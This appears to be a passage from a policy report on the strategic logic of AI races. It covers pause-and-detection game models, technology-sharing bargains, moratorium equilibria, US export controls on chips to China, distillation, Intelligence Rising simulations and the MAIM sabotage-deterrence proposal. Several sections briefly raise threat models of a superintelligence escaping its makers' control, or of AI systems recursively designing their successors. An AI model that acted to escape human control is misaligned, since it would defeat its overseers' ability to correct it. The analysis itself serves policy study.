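In the second and third columns, a willing rival stops now. There is a 40 percent chance that the rival races on, so stopping together is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5.3 = 14.1. Waiting for proof protects the firm against a rival that races on, but if the rival has stopped, waiting prolongs the danger until the firm finds out.

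With a 20-year lag, proof arrives so late that the firm does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait for it. With a ten-year lag, waiting is slightly better, so both firms wait and neither stops. Stopping first is still no better than racing for ever. With a five-year lag, stopping first is better than racing for ever, which gives willing firms a way out of the race. The chance that two willing firms never stop is then at most 47 percent, falling to at most 9 percent with a one-year lag.

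For a firm with this much trust, the harmful range is a lag of about 7 to 11.5 years. If better monitoring shortened the lag to somewhere in this range, it would destroy an agreement to stop together without putting anything in its place. Monitoring also can't replace trust entirely, because even with instant detection, a firm in this example would stop first only if it were at least 26 percent confident in its rival.

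The model assumes that news about a rival is conclusive when it arrives. In practice, it is hard to prove that a rival has stopped, because an analyst who finds no hidden project may have missed one. Detecting a stop therefore probably takes longer than detecting a build-up.

### When firms can slow down and speed up again

A firm that pauses can usually restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. As safety research advances, the safe level of capability rises steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below that level. If either firm is above it, the risk continues even during a pause, until the safe level catches up. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the safe level rises.

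If the yearly risk above the safe level is a constant λ, the possible outcomes are:

| Yearly risk | What equilibrium allows |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.04 as before, and safety advancing at half of full speed, the limits on risk are 2 and 4 percent a year. The lower limit is the profit growth that two firms give up by pacing together, so below it both would rather race. Above the upper limit, a leader at the safe level would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Faster safety research lowers both limits, to 1 and 2 percent if safety advances at three-quarters of full speed.

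Suppose the risk is 3 percent, a level at which the firms could end up either pacing together or racing together. Pacing together is worth 33.3 years of current profit to each firm, and racing together is worth 25. A firm that raced while its rival kept pacing forever would get 50. Each firm holds back only because it expects the other to respond if it races, which is why observation matters so much.

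The firms also need to be close enough to the safe level. Two equally capable firms that had already gone beyond it would pause to let safety catch up if that took no more than about six years, but would otherwise keep racing.

Internal models give a cheat time to build up a lead. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag of *L* years. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react, and the rival may never close it. Applying their formula to the same example gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

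| Yearly risk | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 1.7 years |
| 2.2% | 3.4 years |
| 3% | 20 years |
| 4% or more | Any |

Secrecy about internal models is therefore most harmful when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a firm could shorten the lag. However, racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this part of the model, so firms may still race even when openness makes pacing possible.

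### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also reward a laggard for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that make AI discoveries at random. Any discovery might produce transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the state that gets it first and lasting harm to the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

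The leader gains because it is sure to finish first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research. Both states face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Sharing technology can work better than paying cash when a leader wants a laggard to stop racing. If the leader only pays cash, the gap widens until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will not agree to the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

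*The IAEA Solution* finds that when the rewards for finishing first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the rivals avoided a race when the laggard was two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind preferred to race because it had a good chance of winning. When the gap was three or more, the leader faced too little threat to keep sharing.

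The bargain can also hold when monitoring is poor. Stafford and Trager first suppose that the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. A laggard that cheats cannot use its discoveries without exposing the research, and an accident would expose it too. Secret research is therefore not worthwhile if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging.

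They suppose instead that the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule, and a missed delivery ends the deal. An unlucky leader might run out of discoveries to share, and the deal would then collapse even though no one had cheated.

Both results hold only for some values of the inputs, and in both cases at least one side can see the other. The side that is behind also has to accept that its rival will win, which a government that fears permanent domination might refuse to do no matter the consequences.

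The nuclear precedent is mixed too. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and negotiators added promises to share civilian nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968. But some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

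### Could a moratorium serve each state's own interest?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, often argue that any state would gain by breaking it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that this depends on how much states fear losing control of the technology. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The model has five parameters:

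- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- σ is the uncertainty of the contest. When it is low, a small advantage almost guarantees victory.
- *s* is the chance that the winner's AI is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

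The chance of winning follows the formula in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, with the decisiveness *m* equal to 1/σ. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 in capability and gives up the same amount of safety.

For two equally capable states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these ranges of *C*:

| Assumptions | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
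| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | above 5.9 |

Pausing becomes easier when winning matters less or when the contest is less predictable. If the gap is large, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, this happens when the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

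For evenly matched states, information about each other's plans matters only in the middle range, where they again face a coordination game. With *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 3, a state should pause if it sees at least a 48 percent chance that its rival will pause. If *C* is 5, a 20 percent chance is enough.

The result depends heavily on how the model defines a pause. In the model, a state that pauses can still win the race, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. A real moratorium might end with the safety problem unsolved. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures only doubt about who wins.

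Some argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. This is weak evidence about what governments would give up to avoid a catastrophe, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Two rational players who agree about the danger

All of these models have two players, but the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms if they see each other's choices immediately, since every firm still racing would see each one stop. Doubt becomes a bigger problem as the number of rivals grows. If a firm is 60 percent confident in each of two rivals, and their choices are independent, it can be only 36 percent confident in both. With four rivals, it can be only 13 percent confident in all of them.

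In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the players also know the risk and agree about it. Suppose one of the firms in the detection example thinks the yearly risk is 5 percent rather than 10. It would keep racing even after seeing its rival stop, because a year of racing raises its profit by 8 percent. Evidence about the danger might persuade it to stop, but faster detection could not.

The risk may also continue after development stops, for instance because people still use a dangerous model. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this case, how quickly the risk grows restrains firms, rather than how high it already is. In the example with the ceiling, if firms discount future profit at 5 percent, they would continue developing until the yearly risk reached 20 percent instead of 8. Firms that already face a high permanent risk have less future profit to protect.

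Rational leaders might also have reasons to race that the models omit. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party has to win the next election, so it may prefer a policy that looks strong now to one that serves the country later. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

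### When the players are states

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their models might also apply to the United States and China. But in their models, a firm that falls behind only earns less, whereas a government may fear that a rival could use a short lead to do lasting damage. Such a government needs to be able to detect cheating in time to respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumed work, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. The leader therefore has up to 12 months to detect the cheating and restart its own programme.

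Monitoring can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1 for an open race, and 3.2 for a successful breakout, which means secretly leaving the agreement and gaining a decisive lead. If the follower has a 32 percent chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as restraint. Monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to find a violation would provide that chance within the 12-month window. But if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three.

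The leader's window shrinks during the pause, even though the gap in capability stays the same. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up after one year of the pause, and 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring therefore has to keep improving. In Gan's example, it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country after about 19 months. Halving the cost delays that point to about 32 months.

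Closely matched countries have even less time. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's original monitoring cost, the two countries could not sustain an agreement.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence and on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, after the pause's scheduled end.

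The benefit of pausing depends just as much on assumptions. With a two-year mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if the first country to reach that level can end the danger from both programmes, and 79 percent if it can't.

Gan also finds that restraint among one country's firms can raise the risk of catastrophe when a foreign rival keeps racing. In one simulation, the leading country slows development whenever its monthly risk would exceed a fixed ceiling. If the follower is ignored, this cuts the chance that the leader's programme causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With the follower included, the chance of a catastrophe from either programme rises from 80 to 97 percent, because the ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

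## What happens when governments respond by racing or by holding the rival back?

A government that doubts its rival will slow down can try to develop AI faster, hold the rival back, or do both. The United States has tried both since 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Many supporters of these policies believe the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. Critics reply that if this is true, a race is even more dangerous, because the rival will believe it too.

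### The argument for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent machines to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the lagging country, because the leading one could find its submarines and shoot down its missiles.

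Aschenbrenner also thinks China could win because it can make adequate chips, builds power stations faster than the United States, and could steal American methods from poorly guarded laboratories. A dictator with robot police would not have to fear a coup or a revolt, so the dictatorship might be permanent. He says he values democracy because it can correct its mistakes, which such a dictatorship could not do.

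Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control, while a country two months ahead could not. He considers a treaty fanciful because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it. He would rather the United States win a clear lead and then impose safety rules on everyone else, as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons.

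American officials have adopted much of this language. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at almost all mental work. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race. A year later President Trump said that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", according to Asia Times (2026). The safety part has had less influence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

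### The same premises, the opposite conclusion

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then ask what China would do if it saw an American project nearing success. It would face permanent subjection, so it might attack the data centres while it still could. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

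- China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the power, chips and people it would need.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

Good security would not solve the problem, because if China can't keep up by stealing the project's results, it has more reason to attack.

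If the premise is true, losing control is also more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if it escaped their control. It would give them a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, which would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even if the project stayed under control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to save.

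Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a coordination game. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival shows restraint, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

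Aschenbrenner would dispute the value of 2 for racing alone, since he thinks a country in that position could use its lead to make the technology safe. If racing alone were worth 8, a state would need to be 33 percent confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well things would go for a country that won the race.

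Even a state that fears superintelligence might build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about its survival would build the system. But if inspections cut the chance of China building one below 10 percent, the same government would hold back.

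### Would the winner really dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning the race would bring dominance. A very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country that had only today's models, but not one whose models were slightly less advanced. The winner would then need a long lead, which is hard to keep because a follower can steal a finished model or train its own on the leader's outputs, and each further advance may take the leader more resources than the last.

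Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that racing leaves enough time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Supporters of racing answer that more capable models are better subjects for safety research and can help do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but point out that better models would not make parliaments or treaty negotiators work much faster.

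They make their case by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. At first, shared restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the added danger, and that of racing alone to 3 because dominance is doubtful, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race.

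The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a catastrophe might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, a government would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Their main answer is that a rival's choice can be influenced. Racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and a government that holds back can still use threats or agreements to change what the rival does.

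| Question | What the case for racing needs | What critics answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the first superintelligence bring dominance? | Yes, even with a fairly short lead | Katzke and Futerman: if so, rivals may attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: perhaps not |
| Will the rival race whatever we do? | Yes, or probably | Its choice depends partly on ours |
| Would the leader use its lead for safety? | Yes | Nothing forces it to |
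| Could an agreement hold? | No, because breakout is too easy | Perhaps, with good verification |

The two criticisms rest on different assumptions, but together they imply that racing can succeed only if superintelligence is powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state and that state does nothing effective about it beforehand.

### Is China racing?

An arms race, as defined at the start, requires only that each side speeds up because the other does. A race to superintelligence also requires each side to be trying to build superintelligence first. The United States and China could be in an arms race without being in a race to superintelligence.

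China wants to lead in AI, and a 2017 government plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about getting businesses, public services and households to use the technology. Asia Times reports that Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that China's advantage lay in its factories, its many industries and its cost-conscious business owners, and had never been in building the largest model.

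Spending supports the same conclusion. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone, much of it on data centres. But American controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so this gap is weaker evidence about Chinese aims than it looks.

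In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave other reasons to think that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies released the weights of leading models for free. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found less secrecy and fewer technology controls in AI development than in the nuclear arms race. It quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

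Some of these signs have weakened since. The CIA's briefings to American companies and the chip rule of November 2026 are what we would expect if governments had begun to treat AI as a contest. Some Chinese business leaders also talk openly about superintelligence, including Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who described a path to it in September 2025. A company's ambition is not a state programme, but an American analyst could reasonably wonder how long the two will stay separate in China.

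### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that calling AI development a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it could make caution look like defeat and persuade other governments to join in. American technology companies also use the idea of a race to argue against regulation. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, OpenAI has argued that limits on its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in a race with China.

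The reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 gives some idea of how this works in practice. The Chinese company released its R1 model on 20 January. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would bring some releases forward.

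Much of the alarm over R1 came from mistaking the cost of one training run for the cost of the whole project. Anyone could test the model, but testing it does not show what it cost to develop.

It is hard to find spending that the alarm over R1 caused. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres, on 21 January, before the panic. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data-centre spending even earlier. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 came out that the model was about two weeks away.

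R1's effect on policy is easier to see. Members of Congress called for tighter chip controls, and in April the government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Officials had been considering the requirement before R1, and reversed the decision in July. In China, DeepSeek's founder joined other business leaders at a meeting with Xi Jinping in February. *The Wall Street Journal* soon reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Both governments had started to treat a commercial product as a national asset, although neither had adopted a crash programme to build superintelligence.

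### Denying the rival chips

The United States tries to slow China down mainly through chip controls. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. In October 2022 Washington banned sales of Nvidia's leading chips to China, so Nvidia designed slightly weaker ones that the rules allowed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these, the H800. Washington banned the H800 too in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many.

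This is why both sides could cite DeepSeek as evidence. Opponents of the export controls said it showed that Chinese engineers could manage without the best chips. Supporters, including Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said it showed the controls needed to be stricter.

American policy has not moved steadily in either direction. In January 2026 officials began to consider applications to sell powerful chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters had to show that they would sell China no more than half as much computing power as they shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A government that believed the first superintelligence would rule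 the world would be unlikely to sell its rival so much of the computing power needed to build one.

Later rules closed some of the ways around the controls. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Chinese developer could still train a model on rented Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia.

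A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. By early December the rule was too new for anyone to measure its effects. Enforcing it will be difficult because outsiders can rarely tell who is renting a chip.

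### Stopping a rival from copying models

Chip controls do not stop distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation can save a developer much of the cost of working out how to produce such answers independently.

Shortly before the May 2026 leaders' summit in Beijing, the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. The administration was also considering sanctions against Moonshot, Asia Times reported.

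Preventing distillation is mostly up to companies, since they control access to their models. They can block users in China, check customers' identities and look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of systematic questions. But someone copying a model can spread the questions over many accounts, and each question may look like ordinary use. The surest protection is to keep a model internal, but then the company loses customers and outsiders know less about its progress.

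### Do the controls slow China or make it more self-reliant?

There is good evidence that the export controls have slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that a third of China's AI compute was smuggled in, and smugglers would have had little reason to do this if Chinese chips had been as good and plentiful.

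Chinese commentators say that the controls encourage self-reliance. According to Asia Times, the general view in China was that more restrictions would push Chinese companies to build a complete AI industry of their own. It quoted a July 2026 *Global Times* commentary, which argued that Washington no longer expected to knock China out of the competition and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. State media have a motive to say that foreign pressure is useless. But Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, listed access to technology and looser export controls among the things China really wanted from talks, which suggests that the controls are doing harm.

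Asia Times also reports that the controls led Chinese companies to use second-hand chipmaking machines, foreign data centres and distillation. Chinese developers have adopted designs that need less computing, such as "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a model to answer each question. It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused, because American companies also use mixture of experts to save money, and China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022.

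Beijing's conduct is better evidence for the self-reliance argument. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. They seem to have decided that a domestic chip industry was worth some delay. Lifting the controls may therefore not undo their effect on Chinese policy.

Both effects can be real, and which matters more depends on the time horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls immediately halve China's compute, but the investment they prompt then raises it by 10 percent a year relative to what it would have been without them. After three years, China would still have a third less compute than without the controls. After about seven, it would have caught up to that level and would then move ahead of it. This helps explain why people who expect superintelligence within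 a few years tend to favour strict controls, while people who expect a long commercial contest worry more about creating a competitor.

Controls can also bring retaliation. In September 2025 the United States extended some export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments suspended both measures for a year after their leaders met in October. China may have wanted leverage before that meeting anyway, but the exchange showed that China could also withhold essential goods.

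### What players do in simulated races

No race to superintelligence has ended yet, so some researchers study how one might unfold through role-play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game's goal is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

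Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the available technologies. It can keep its choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, often with dice, and a final roll decides whether the most advanced AI is safe.

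Spying was common, and players often stole research or models near the end of a game. Several teams often reached the final technology in the same turn, so a lead that had lasted most of the game could disappear. In quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, much as Katzke and Futerman predict. Players rarely managed to negotiate a good agreement once the end was near. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or build the technology together, at least one team usually cheated.

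Holding the rival back worked only partly. In about a third of the more recent games, China used force against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, mainly because of competition for chips. Cutting off the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and made relations between the teams less stable.

The games went best when governments coordinated, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a promise to respect each other's independence was vital. A country that expects to survive losing the race has less reason to attack the winner. But the promise is hard to make believable, because the winner might be strong enough to break it.

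These findings are closer to experienced opinion than to measurement. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote up the results, partly from memory. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they give no counts for most patterns. Players came mainly from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to. Their portrayal of China as the more careful government reflects what they imagined and doesn't show what Beijing would do. The rules also influenced the results, since the designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Players also knew that the game would end, so they had much less reason to keep a promise on the last turn.

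One result still bears directly on Aschenbrenner's plan for racing, which needs a leader that will stop near the end to make its technology safe. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the final technology whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. Players did sometimes agree to pause well before the final stage, and those games tended to go better.

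## Can threats of sabotage stop a rival from racing?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence, since whoever controlled the only one could dominate every other country. If every government expects this, none may dare to build one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

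### How the threat would work

MAIM targets projects that could upset the balance of power. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even the developer's allies would have reason to fear it.

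The mildest possible response is espionage, which governments already practise. More severe responses are, in order, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

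Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell one another which projects would provoke a response and how severe it would be. They would build data centres far from cities, so a strike would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to depend on spies and weapons at first, and hope it will hold for some years until governments can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

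*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as both a prediction and a recommendation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney find it unclear which of the two the paper is defending. The difference matters because governments might sabotage each other's projects even if doing so made everyone less safe.

### Why an expected loss of power can lead to an attack

The political scientist James Fearon explained the temptation to strike early in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some peaceful bargain that both would prefer. A coming shift in power can make that bargain impossible, because the state about to grow stronger cannot commit to honouring it later.

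Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would leave each of them 10 worse off. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either side. An equal split would give each of them 50 without a war. But in two years, one state's AI will raise its chance of winning to 90 percent. Fighting will then be worth 80 to that state, so it will refuse to give the other more than 20. The declining state can fight now for 40 or wait and get at most 20. Unless the rising state can hand over enough in the meantime to make up the difference, the declining state does better to fight now, even though both know the war is wasteful. Even a sincere promise of an equal split would not help, since nothing would force the rising state to keep it.

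A government might lose much less by attacking an AI project than by fighting a war. Suppose it expects to lose 100 if its rival succeeds and 20 if it strikes, and is certain that a strike would stop the project. It will strike once it thinks the rival is more than 20 percent likely to succeed, because 0.2 × 100 = 20. At 25 percent, it would attack even though it thought the rival would probably fail. A false alarm could therefore start a war even if both governments had reasoned correctly.

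More generally, the government strikes when the rival's chance of success is above:

*cost of striking ÷ (loss if the rival succeeds × chance that the strike works)*

| Loss if the rival succeeds | Cost of striking | Chance that the strike works | Strike if the rival's chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| 30 | 20 | 100% | 67% |
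| 400 | 20 | 100% | 5% |

Fearon thinks the loss would be smaller than supporters of MAIM suppose. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that advanced AI will not let one country disarm another that has a well-protected nuclear arsenal. An attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network. A nuclear state could therefore still resist invasion or blackmail, however rich and inventive its rival became.

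Governments that agreed with Fearon would be closer to the fourth row of the table than to the first, but leaders act on their own beliefs. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation who wrote another chapter of the collection, advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AI could do for its armed forces. Companies looking for investment have an incentive to exaggerate, and Mueller thinks they influence opinion more than the US government does. Their promises could move a frightened rival towards the last row.

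### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence has some advantages that MAIM would lack.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A missile launch is unmistakable | Capability grows gradually |
| Visible violation | Radar and satellites detect missiles in flight | Outsiders may miss a secret method or an internal model |
| Credible threat | Enough weapons survive a first strike to destroy the attacker | Sabotage might only delay the project, and could provoke a war |
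| Reward for restraint | A state that does not attack keeps its own deterrent | A state that stops could still lose to a rival that continues |

Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by this standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, so the victim has to survive and know whom to punish. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, which requires neither. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

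That comparison answers the objections about revenge, but a strike can also drive a project into hiding, as Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor did in Iraq. The next strike is then harder to aim.

### Where is the red line?

MIRI doubts that a government could define the forbidden activity. AI systems already do a steadily growing share of AI research. A developer can move towards full automation in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. A developer also can't easily avoid the forbidden activity, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. Even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training it.

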